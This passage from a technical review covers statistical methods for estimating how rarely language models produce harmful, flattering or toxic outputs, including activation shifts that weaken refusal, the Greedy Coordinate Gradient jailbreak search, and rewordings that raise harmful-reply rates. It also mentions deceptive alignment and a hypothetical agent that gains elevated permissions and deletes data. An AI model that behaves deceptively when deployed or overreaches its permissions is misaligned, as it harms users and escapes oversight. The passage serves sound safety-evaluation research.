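draws. If the base model is its own proposal, the divergence is log(1/P(A)) and the rule gives 1/P(A), the average number of draws per hit. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so the number of draws grows exponentially with length.

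| Average divergence per token | Draws for 50 tokens | Draws for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 7 × 10^10 |

These requirements are order-of-magnitude estimates. The rule is reliable when the logarithms of the weights are close to their average for most texts in the conditioned distribution. This is plausible if the mismatches are small and spread over many tokens, but not if the proposal gives too little probability to one whole way of producing the event.

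### A proposal that misses one route

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request with probability 10^-4. It complies at once with probability 8 × 10^-5, and refuses but then complies with probability 2 × 10^-5. The proposal distribution raises the first probability to 1/2 but lowers the second to 10^-6.

| Route | Base model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 8 × 10^-5 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
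| Refuses, then complies | 2 × 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 20 |

In 99.9% of batches of 1,000 draws, every harmful reply complies immediately. About 500 replies then have a weight of 0.00016 each, and the estimate is about 8 × 10^-5. The standard error calculated from the draws is only 3% of the estimate, but the true value is 25% higher than the estimate, about eight standard errors away. The error is hard to detect from such a batch because all the weights in A are equal and the calculated standard error is small.

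About one batch in a thousand contains a reply that refuses and then complies. That reply's weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 0.02, which is 200 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but they also make its variance four times that of plain sampling, even though half the proposal's replies are harmful. The scarcity is 1, but the dispersion is about 40,000. The exponential rule gives about 17 draws, but a relative error of 10% takes four million.

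In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) find the same pattern for sums of many independent random quantities. With too few draws, a poor proposal either produces no hits or in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the target, which in the example is complying at once.

Such a proposal can still be useful despite its high variance. Plain sampling has a lower variance, but 90% of its batches of 1,000 draws contain no harmful reply and give an estimate of zero. The proposal's estimate is only about 20% too low in nearly every batch. Choi and Glynn give a similar example, in which an average can be unusually low or unusually high, and the high values are much more likely. A proposal aimed at the high values can have infinite variance but often does better in practice than plain sampling.

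The error in the estimate depends on how much of P(A) comes from the missing route, which can't be determined from the draws. If the proposal had produced only replies that refuse and then comply, its estimates would look just as stable but would be a fifth of the true value.

### Shifting the model's activations

Angell and colleagues use an unsafe version of the base model as the proposal. They make it by shifting the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token, in a direction that makes a chosen behaviour more likely, such as complying with harmful requests, flattering the user or inventing facts. This takes no further training, and they can adjust the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces harmful replies more often, but those replies are less like the base model's own harmful replies.

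Two other settings keep the proposal close to the base model:

- Mixing averages the next-token probabilities of the shifted model and the base model, giving the base model a share α.
- Switching lets the base model write the rest of the reply alone after a set number of tokens.

Mixing and switching both limit the importance weights. With mixing, each token contributes a factor of at most 1/α, and after the switch every factor is 1. If α is 0.5 and the switch comes after ten tokens, a reply's weight is at most 2^10, or 1,024. Switching early makes sense for harmful requests because the opening words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses.

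An older form of mixing chooses one of the two models at random for each whole text. If each model is chosen half the time, no weight can exceed 2. In the two-route example, this reduces the variance from four times that of plain sampling to about two fifths of that of plain sampling. The rare overestimates become smaller, but 99% of batches of 1,000 draws would still miss the replies that refuse and then comply, so the typical estimate would still be about 20% too low.

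To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest divergence KL(p(·|A) ‖ q). This is the same divergence that determines the number of draws in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. The program first draws replies using random combinations of settings. It then scores each combination φ by

− average of [ weight(y) × h(y) × log qφ(y) ]

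where h(y) is 1 if the judge model considers the reply harmful and 0 if not, and qφ is the proposal with settings φ. The best combination has the lowest score. Scoring a new combination requires no new replies, just one pass through the network for each existing one. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for all of them. The score can only take account of harmful replies that some combination produced, so a route that none of them found has no influence on the choice.

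### Agreement with brute force

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling estimates from 1,000 draws with brute-force estimates from 10,000 plain draws for each of the 313 harmful requests in their repeated-sampling experiment. The two generally agreed for all five models. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than brute force, and that 500 draws are enough for probabilities of about 10^-4. When they compared several strengths of the shift, the tuned proposal had the smallest error for every model.

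They also measured flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request for which the 10,000 plain draws contained no harmful reply, which is 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. It also can't test probabilities much below 10^-4. A request with a true probability of 10^-5 has only about a 10% chance of producing any harmful reply in 10,000 draws, and if it does, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the importance-sampling estimates are accurate for harmful replies that occur at least once in several thousand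 draws, but not for much rarer ones.

Some of the published estimates are far smaller. For a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply is 5 × 10^-12. Confirming this to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 2 × 10^13 draws. Seeing no harmful reply in 10,000 draws gives an upper limit 60 million times the estimate.

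The estimate is probably too low. It shows that Phi-4 would almost never write the particular harmful replies sampled from the proposal, but Phi-4 may comply in other ways that the proposal rarely or never produces. P(A) also includes replies that the judge flags by mistake, so if the estimate were right, the judge would wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's replies to this request, which is hard to believe of a neural classifier. The estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B on this request is doubtful for the same reasons. For a differently worded version of the request, the estimate is 0.14, which is large enough to check with a few dozen plain draws.

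### An outside test

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, using requests from the same benchmark. They averaged five estimates, each from 1,024 draws.

| Type of request | Brute-force probability | Average estimate | Error | Harmful share of the proposal's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.88% |
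| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.39% |

These errors are large, probably because the proposal produced harmful replies about as rarely as the base model did, as the last column shows. It therefore hardly reduced the scarcity, while its unequal weights added dispersion. Plain sampling with 1,024 draws has a standard error of about 19% for the disinformation requests, and averaging five such estimates reduces it to 9%. Liu and colleagues' proposal seems to have been much weaker than Angell and colleagues', so the test is poor evidence about what a well-tuned shift can achieve, though it suggests that the tuning is easy to get wrong.

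Their test on toxic children's stories shows the opposite problem. Such stories had a probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5, but made up 45% of the proposal's samples. Even so, their importance weights varied so much that the estimates were less precise than plain sampling. The estimates, each from 14,336 draws, had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, compared with about 2.9 × 10^-5 for plain sampling with as many draws.

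A proposal also suits only the event it was built for. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counts as toxic, then reused the stories they had already drawn. The estimate was 3% too high for the original event, 20% too low after a small reduction in the threshold and 58% too low after a large one. The lower thresholds added mildly toxic stories to the event. The proposal had not been built to ensure enough of these, and the ideal proposal for the original event would never produce them.

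### Changing the model's parameters

Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the base model to serve as the proposal. It adds a small set of adjustable parameters, the numbers that training sets, instead of changing all the network's existing ones. A change to the parameters affects the next-token probabilities after every prefix, so the method doesn't need a separate correction for each prefix.

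Because the first batches will contain no text in A, Yang and colleagues guide the training with a surrogate, a score that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely, even if no text in the batch is in A. For the event that a text contains a certain token v, the surrogate is the average over all positions of

log q(v | prefix)

The program repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. It draws 128 texts from the current proposal.
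2. It computes the surrogate S and a penalty R for departing from the base model.
3. It adjusts the parameters to raise the average of S − λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. It adjusts λ according to how unequal the importance weights are.

It then freezes the proposal and draws new texts for the estimate, counting only those that are truly in A. An imperfect surrogate can make the estimate noisy but doesn't change what it measures.

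The penalty is the sum over all positions of

KL( q(next | prefix) ‖ p(next | prefix) )

so each prefix provides information about every token in the vocabulary, not just the one the program drew. The more obvious choice would be D itself. But the texts that contribute most to D are those the proposal rarely writes, so a batch usually misses them. In the two-route example, D is about 20,000, and 99.9% of batches of 1,000 draws contain no sign of it. The corresponding reverse KL within A is only 0.22, and nearly all of it comes from replies that comply at once, which every batch contains. It is easy to measure for this reason, but its small value also means that the penalty does little to prevent the loss of a route that carries a fifth of P(A).

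No fixed λ suits all events. If λ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few texts that score well on the surrogate, and if it is too large, the event remains rare. The program therefore raises λ when the effective sample size is below a target and lowers it when the size is above the target. While fewer than 10% of the texts are in A, the target is 0.5% of the batch. Once 10% are, the program uses only the texts in A, and the target is 10% of their number. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size only to adjust λ, not as proof that the proposal covers the event.

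### Tests on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely. Most of their 319 events required a text to contain one particular token. For these, each text y from the base model gives an estimate of

sum over positions of p(v | prefix), up to the first appearance of v

Every text thus contributes a small positive amount, whether or not v appears in it. With about a million texts, the standard error was around 1% even for events with a probability of 10^-9. This calculation would estimate such probabilities better than Iterative Unalignment, but it depends on the event having a simple form. Yang and colleagues allowed the methods they compared to record only whether each text was in A, so that the test would be relevant to other events.

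In one example, GPT-2 Small has a probability of 1.44 × 10^-8 of generating the token "soDeliveryDate" within ten tokens of "Once upon a time". The trained proposal generated the token in 26% of its texts, and the importance sampling estimate of this probability was 1.29 × 10^-8.

The table shows how many draws each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The rows for a single token are averages over ten events.

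| Event for GPT-2 Small | P(A) | Plain draws | Draws from the proposal | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in this order | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| One token, texts of 10 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
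| One token, texts of 50 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, importance sampling reduced computation more than 800-fold on average at every text length and level of accuracy shown. At 50 tokens, the estimate took 37 minutes on one graphics card instead of about 25 days. However, accuracy to within a factor of ten is a loose standard, and even the strictest level shown allows an error of about a factor of three. With only 128 draws after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were usually within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

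For common events, training the proposal takes more time than it saves. For GPT-2 Small, training takes as long as about 46,000 plain draws. Plain sampling needs about 3/P(A) draws to meet the standard in the table, since that many draws contain at least one hit 95% of the time. The two methods therefore take the same time when the event's probability is about 6 × 10^-5. Another test used a simple profanity classifier, which adds up one score per word. At its strictest threshold, the event had a probability of 8.6 × 10^-5 in texts of ten tokens. Iterative Unalignment needed only 64 draws instead of 34,858, but including training it would take about 213 seconds, compared with 160 for plain sampling.

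The gains were also smaller when the three tokens could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover more possible sequences. Errors were also larger for Gemma-2, which has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and a vocabulary five times as large. No test used texts longer than 50 tokens, so the tests don't show how well the penalty controls the weights over a reply of several hundred tokens.

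Yang and colleagues also trained activation shifts with the same surrogate and penalty. On 50-token texts, the shifts lost more of their advantage than parameter changes did as the required accuracy increased. The shifts had far fewer adjustable numbers, so they could not match the base model's probabilities as closely. Angell and colleagues' proposals also use mixing and switching, so this result does not test them. A single direction may also work better for refusal than for the appearance of an arbitrary token.

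Without gradients from the surrogate, the results were worse. In one alternative, the program trained the model on the highest-scoring texts it had already drawn, using their importance weights. This made three tokens only 1.4 to 9 times as common, an increase far too small for rare events. Without the importance weights, the proposal concentrated on the texts it had seen, and the estimated probability was far too low.

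### Examples of the event or a surrogate

A surrogate can score some texts outside A highly without doing much harm, because those texts count as zero in the estimate and only waste draws. Giving low scores to part of A is more serious, because training then shifts probability away from that part and the penalty can't restore it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards the delete command also rewards failed attempts made without the permissions, which is acceptable. But if the agent could destroy the same data by overwriting it, training on this surrogate would make the proposal less likely to use that route, and the estimate would probably be too low.

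A small test supports the need for a close match between the proposal and the event. Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce the token "connect" and then used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was smallest when the event was "connect" alone. It was larger when other tokens also counted as the event, and when the event required other tokens in addition to "connect".

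In the main tests, the surrogates were close to ideal because the event was the appearance of known tokens or a high total of known word scores. The right surrogate for dangerous advice or deception is much less clear. The gradient of a neural judge is one option, but as with SConE, it may be close to zero around ordinary replies. The 800-fold savings are therefore evidence that the training works with a good surrogate, but not that a good surrogate exists for the failures developers worry about.

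Yang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing examples of the event, which may be as hard to obtain as the estimate itself. This is a strong objection to the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues when the event is a yes-or-no property, because training them requires drawing texts in A. It is a weaker objection to the method of Angell and colleagues, who find the direction that weakens refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect. The shifted models then produce plenty of harmful replies for the tuning. For flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues get examples by instructing the model to flatter or to invent facts.

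The objection does apply to a failure that nobody has managed to elicit. But writing a surrogate for such a failure also requires a good idea of what the failure would look like. Yang and colleagues left Angell and colleagues' method out of their comparison because it needs examples, so no direct test shows which of the two methods is more accurate on the same event.

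## Reaching a rare output through less rare ones

Importance sampling needs a second model that produces the target event often. Splitting samples only from the base model, but it needs a score that rises as a text gets closer to the event. Splitting estimates how often texts reach a modest score, then how often those texts reach a higher one, and so on up to the event.

### Six factors of one tenth

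Suppose the event A is that a text's score s is at least L6, and let L1 to L5 be lower thresholds in rising order. Any text that passes one threshold also passes all the lower ones, so

P(A) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ L6 | s ≥ L5)

If each of the six factors is 0.1, P(A) is 10^-6. A thousand independent draws estimate a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of six such estimates has a relative error of about 23%. Reducing this to 10% takes 5,400 draws per factor, or 32,400 in total, while plain sampling needs 100 million. The total grows as the square of the number of factors, so a probability of 10^-9 takes about 73,000 draws, while plain sampling needs 10^11.

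*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Plain draws give the first factor, but each later one requires texts from the base model conditioned on passing the previous threshold. Parulekar and Liu, who apply splitting to a model's activations instead of its texts, describe a version that chooses the thresholds as it goes. For texts, it could work as follows:

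1. Draw 1,000 texts and score them.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the best 100 texts reach, which makes the factor 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 texts again.
4. Vary the copies with a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the base model's distribution above the threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the threshold reaches the event. The last factor is the share of texts in A.

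A simple way to vary a copy is to cut it at a random token, have the base model write the rest, and keep the result only if it still passes the threshold.

The calculation of 32,400 draws assumes that this step makes the copies independent. If the 1,000 texts after each round of copying remain so alike that they give only as much information as 100 independent ones, the error in estimating a probability of 10^-6 rises from 23% to 68%. The score must also take many values, because with a yes-or-no verifier the first 1,000 texts all score zero and there is no best tenth to keep.

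Even a graded score can lead the search the wrong way. Suppose most mildly toxic stories describe a quarrel, but most extremely toxic ones describe a war. If all the stories that survive the early rounds are about quarrels, the chain must rewrite one almost from the start to reach a story about a war. It will rarely do so, so the estimate will usually be too low.

### Cutting a story and writing it again

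Tilted distributions can replace the thresholds. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues tested this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Every story continued the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for 100 tokens.

They used two scores. One is the logarithm of the story's probability under the model. The other is the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader must have reached to understand a text:

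4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A value of 1 corresponds to ages five to six and 14 to a university student. High values are a failure for a model meant to write for children. For each score, the chain targets tilted distributions of the form

p(y) × exp(b × s(y)) / Z(b)

where a positive b favours high scores and a negative b favours low ones. The chain moves between stories by transition path sampling, a method from the simulation of physical systems:

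1. Choose a random position in the current story.
2. Keep everything before it and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new story with probability min(1, exp(b × (new score − old score))).

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The base model's probabilities cancel because each ending's probability appears both in the target and in the chance of proposing it. The method therefore needs only the model's completions and their scores, not its weights or token probabilities. With b = 0.5, the chain accepts every rise in the readability index and accepts a fall from 8 to 6 with 37% probability.

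For each score, Dorman and colleagues ran separate chains towards high and low values. Each chain went through ten tilts of increasing strength, with 40,000 steps at each, so that every tilt started from a story that already suited it fairly well. They discarded the first tenth of the steps at each tilt, and dropped a tilt entirely if its Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, reached 1.1. This left about 7 million of the 8 million stories. The chains generated about 400 million tokens per score, as many as 4.2 million plain stories contain.

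### Combining runs at several tilts

Suppose a score can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 under the base model. Among 10,000 plain draws, about one scores 2. Tilting the distribution so that each extra point multiplies a text's weight by 100 makes the three scores almost equally common, so 3,000 draws contain about 1,000 of each. Dividing these counts by 1, 100 and 10,000 gives 1,000, 10 and 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to one recovers the original probabilities. If the draws are independent, the estimate for a score of 2 has an error of about 5%, compared with about 100% from the 10,000 plain draws.

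One tilt rarely covers the whole range of a real score. Dorman and colleagues combined theirs, along with 200,000 plain stories, using a method from chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It treats all the stories as one sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions. If run k used the tilt b_k and supplied a share a_k of the stories, a story with score s gets the weight

1 / [ sum over runs k of a_k × exp(b_k × s) / Z(b_k) ]

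To estimate P(A), the program averages the weights over all the stories, counting a story outside A as zero. The constants Z(b_k) are unknown, but each is the base model's average of exp(b_k × s), which the weighted stories can also estimate. The program adjusts all the constants until each equals its estimate. Neighbouring runs must produce some of the same scores, because otherwise the data don't determine how common one run's stories are relative to the other's.

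### How far the curves reach

Plain sampling produced 4.2 million stories, so a single hit corresponds to a probability of 2.4 × 10^-7, and many intervals in the tails had no hits. The combined runs gave estimates in those intervals, at densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. Plain sampling found readability values only within the range of the training stories, while the combined curve extended well beyond it. The combined runs also reached further than plain sampling in nearly every case with four other prompts.

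Dorman and colleagues computed 96% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the chains with replacement and recalculating the curve. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimate than those from plain sampling. But they measure only how much the chains differ, so they can't account for a kind of story that no chain reached.

A second check compared estimates from the full runs with those from their first halves. In the tails, some estimates changed by almost as much as their final value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. This conclusion is optimistic, because a change of this size could mean that the first-half estimate was close to zero. There is also no independent value to check the estimates against in the deep tails.

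Many of the stories with the highest readability values were nonsense. One was about a friend called "Trurururu", whose name grew longer through the story. Very long words raise the number of characters per word, and the model gives repetition a high probability once it starts. Chains with strong tilts often got stuck in such stories because almost any new ending scored lower. Dorman and colleagues capped the readability index at 15 to reduce this problem.

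The openings of stories also rarely changed. Only about one cut in twenty falls within the first five of 100 tokens, and a cut there discards nearly everything that made the story unusual, so the chain usually rejects the new version. Dorman and colleagues suggest letting chains at different tilts swap stories, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping its ending.

### Giving unusual beginnings more continuations

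The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies splitting to unfinished texts. It begins with N copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps until the texts are complete:

1. Extend every text by a few tokens from the base model.
2. Group the texts by a measure of progress towards the event.
3. Within each group, draw texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, until every group has about the same number. Share the group's total weight equally among them.

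Suppose seven of eight unfinished texts look harmless and one looks suspicious. The third step reduces the harmless texts to four, each with a weight of 7/32, and makes four copies of the suspicious one, each with a weight of 1/32. The suspicious beginning gets four continuations instead of one, each with a quarter of the original weight. The estimate of P(A) is the total weight of the finished texts in A.

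On average, the copies of a text have the same total weight as the text had before copying. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any grouping, and a poor measure of progress only makes it noisier. The ideal measure is the continuation probability h. Liu and colleagues first used a standard clustering program to group texts with similar model activations, which can contain signs of how a text will end before the words do. Later in each text, they grouped by the verifier's score instead.

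The clustering gives rare kinds of beginning as many continuations as common ones. This helps if the rare kinds include those that lead to the event, but the clustering doesn't identify which groups are likely to lead to it.

The main test used toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues and the activation shifts of Angell and colleagues, using 14,336 samples per estimate and 40 estimates per method. In the table, a method's gain is the number of plain draws that one of its samples is worth. The figures for plain sampling and the gains for twist functions and activation shifts follow from the reference probability and the standard deviations.

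| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 × 10^-5 | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 84% | 1 |
| Twist functions | 1.37 × 10^-5 | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Activation shifts | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10^-5 | 7.0 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, verifier's score only | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
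| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The averages are too uncertain to rank the methods. The reference probability comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million plain draws, so its standard error is about 28%, and the average for the best weighted ensemble has a standard error of about 25%. The spread is more informative, and by that measure the method roughly doubled the value of each sample. Two other ways of using the activations gave gains of 2.02 and 1.01. Without the reference probability, it would be hard to know which to choose.

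The best version almost never returned zero, a clear improvement on plain sampling. But the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the true probability, so many of them must have been far from it. Producing more toxic stories didn't guarantee a better estimate. Grouping by the verifier's score alone made 97% of the final samples toxic, but their weights were so unequal that plain sampling would have been more precise.

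On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment and 26% for illegal goods. Activation shifts gave errors two to five times as large. But these replies were not very rare, and for disinformation the estimates varied about as much as those from 1,024 plain draws would.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues reused their stories for lower toxicity thresholds. Activation shifts became increasingly inaccurate, but one version of the weighted ensemble stayed within 4% of the reference at all four thresholds. The weighted stories represent the base model's whole distribution, so their weights remain valid for any event.

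### When no score measures progress

Some failures have an obvious graded score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to study excessively long and repetitive replies, although it varies the prompt instead of the model's random sampling. Other failures, such as an AI agent deleting important data, either happen or don't. Yang and colleagues object that a useful score for such an event must distinguish between texts in which it hasn't happened. The continuation probability would do this, but it is as hard to obtain as P(A).

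They also tested Dorman and colleagues' chain method on GPT-2 Small. Each event was a particular token appearing within ten tokens, and the score was that token's average log-probability over the ten positions.

| Token | True probability | Chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-4 |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 7.5 × 10^-6 |
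| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-6 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^-8 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |

The chains produced no hits for any event rarer than about 10^-5, and Yang and colleagues warn that chains can pass the Gelman–Rubin check even when they miss such events. Someone relying on that check would not know that the estimate of zero was wrong.

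The test is weaker evidence against the method in general. Yang and colleagues used the same untuned tilts for every event and only 128,000 texts per estimate, compared with 8 million in the original experiment. The tilts were also weak. Even the strongest multiplied a text's weight by only ten when the target token became ten times as likely at every position. "Atten" was about six times as common in the samples as under the base model. A similar increase for "iminary" would produce about 1.3 hits in 128,000 texts, so finding none is unsurprising. Stronger tilts might have produced some hits, or they might have trapped the chains, as happened in the readability test.

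The score used for tilting also doesn't have to be the property that defines the event. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that tilting by a yes-or-no property doesn't work, and propose tilting by a smoother proxy, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe text. The program still uses the yes-or-no property to decide which texts count towards P(A). Iterative Unalignment similarly needs a good score, because it trains its proposal on a surrogate score. Lacking one is therefore a problem for both methods, although Iterative Unalignment made much better use of the same score in this test.

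For the agent, the steps that lead to the deletion could serve as levels. Suppose it gains elevated permissions in one run in 100, then issues a delete command in one in 1,000 of those runs, and the command succeeds one time in ten. The probability of deletion by this route is 10^-6. The second step needs the most runs. Measuring its probability to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs from the point where the agent has the permissions, far fewer than the 100 million complete runs that plain sampling needs.

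If the agent can also destroy the data without elevated permissions, this product is too low because it leaves out that route. Using the same steps as groups in a weighted ensemble avoids this bias, because runs without the permissions keep their weight and still count if they destroy the data. But a limited number of runs may not include any that destroy the data without the permissions.

Resampling on a partial score can also fail in practice. Yang and colleagues tried it on ten token events with probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, scoring each prefix by looking two tokens ahead. On average it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the samples soon descended from a few high-scoring prefixes. Activations might show an approaching failure before the text does, but Liu and colleagues' best gain from using them was about twofold, and their method requires access to the model's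 internals. If neither the text nor the activations change before the agent issues the fatal command, there is no intermediate level to split on, and splitting does no better than plain sampling.

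## Estimating rare failures that depend on the input

The estimates so far concern one fixed prompt, so only the model's reply is random. In deployment the prompt varies too. Suppose two models each give, on average, one harmful reply per million queries. The first has a probability of 10^-6 of replying harmfully to any prompt. The second always replies harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the others. Anyone who resends a prompt often enough will get a harmful reply from the first model, but the second gives one only to a user who sends one of the prompts that trigger it. An estimate of the second model's risk from a single prompt would therefore almost always be zero, even if it were exact for that prompt.

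Real models lie between these extremes. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any trick wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 replies harmfully with probability 9.3 × 10^-7. For one rewording of it, the estimate was 0.19. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, so they also took 100 requests and sampled 100 replies to each original and each worst rewording. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

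### The probability that a random input triggers an output

Wu and Hilton remove chance from the output altogether. Their model always chooses its most probable next token, and the input x comes from a distribution D that they specify exactly. For a target token t, they estimate

P(t) = probability that an input drawn from D makes the model output t

They call this low probability estimation. The target event is now a set of inputs instead of a set of replies.

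One reason to study the problem is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training but badly once it recognises that it is deployed. Nobody can list the inputs that would reveal such a model, but a wide enough D would give each of them some probability, however small, which a good estimator could detect. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe must be very strict, because otherwise some random inputs would trigger one by accident.

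Their 2024 experiments were far more modest, using models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random Spanish tokens, hexadecimal digits, and capital letters after the words "He screamed:". Within each distribution, the tokens are independent. To get reference values, they ran every model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2^16 (65,536) times. With that many runs, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding any input that triggers a token of probability 10^-7.

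### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling, with a proposal over inputs. Both use the target token's logit, the score that the network gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The first method keeps the tokens of the input independent but changes how common they are:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal, which is at first D itself.
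2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and average this effect over the inputs and over earlier rounds.
3. Multiply each token's probability under D by exp(average effect / T), where the number T sets the strength, and rescale.
4. Repeat for 256 rounds. In every round, count each input that triggers the target with its importance weight, and average the results.

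With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes 7.4 times as common relative to one with no effect.

This fails when the tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens of the input are the same, and each could be any of 1,000 equally likely tokens. If the proposal favours one token at both positions, it produces matches often, but nearly all of them repeat that token, and the other 999 matching pairs rarely appear. If it favours no token, matches stay as rare as under D.

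The second method uses a proposal that can represent such combinations, the tilted distribution

q(x) = D(x) × exp(logit of t given x / T) / Z

No program can sample from this distribution directly, so Wu and Hilton use a Markov chain over inputs. At each step, their program picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They adapted the method of suggesting tokens from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for strings that jailbreak a model. The program discards the first third of the steps and weights each remaining input by exp(−logit / T). The estimate is the fraction of the total weight on inputs that trigger the target.

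Ordinary inputs have the largest weights, but the chain rarely visits them, so the total can be too small and the estimate too high. Wu and Hilton found that most of the error came from other steps.

### Recombining activations

Their third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find a single input that triggers the target. It works with the network's last activations, the list of 512 numbers that a final matrix converts into logits:

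1. Run the model on n random inputs from D and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step known as whitening.
3. Choose a direction, and split each activation vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and compute the fraction of the n² combinations that would make t the top token.

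With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs used for the reference values. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program sorts the values of a once and counts how many fall inside each interval, without building every combination.

Recombining saves the most draws when a and b contribute evenly to the event. If a and b are independent and normally distributed, and the event requires their sum to be very large, the method needs roughly 1/√P draws for an event of probability P, or 10,000 for an event of probability 10^-8. If the event depends on a alone, recombining does not help, and the method needs 10^8 draws, like plain sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, so that the single number a contributes as much as possible.

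The method also assumes that a and b are independent, while whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target requires both a and b to be extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 10,000. The method would estimate a probability of 10^-8, but if the same inputs make both extreme, the true probability is 10^-4. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its estimates improved and then levelled off, but remained less accurate than those of the two input searches. More samples would have removed any other error, so the remaining error must come from the independence assumption.

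### Results on small models

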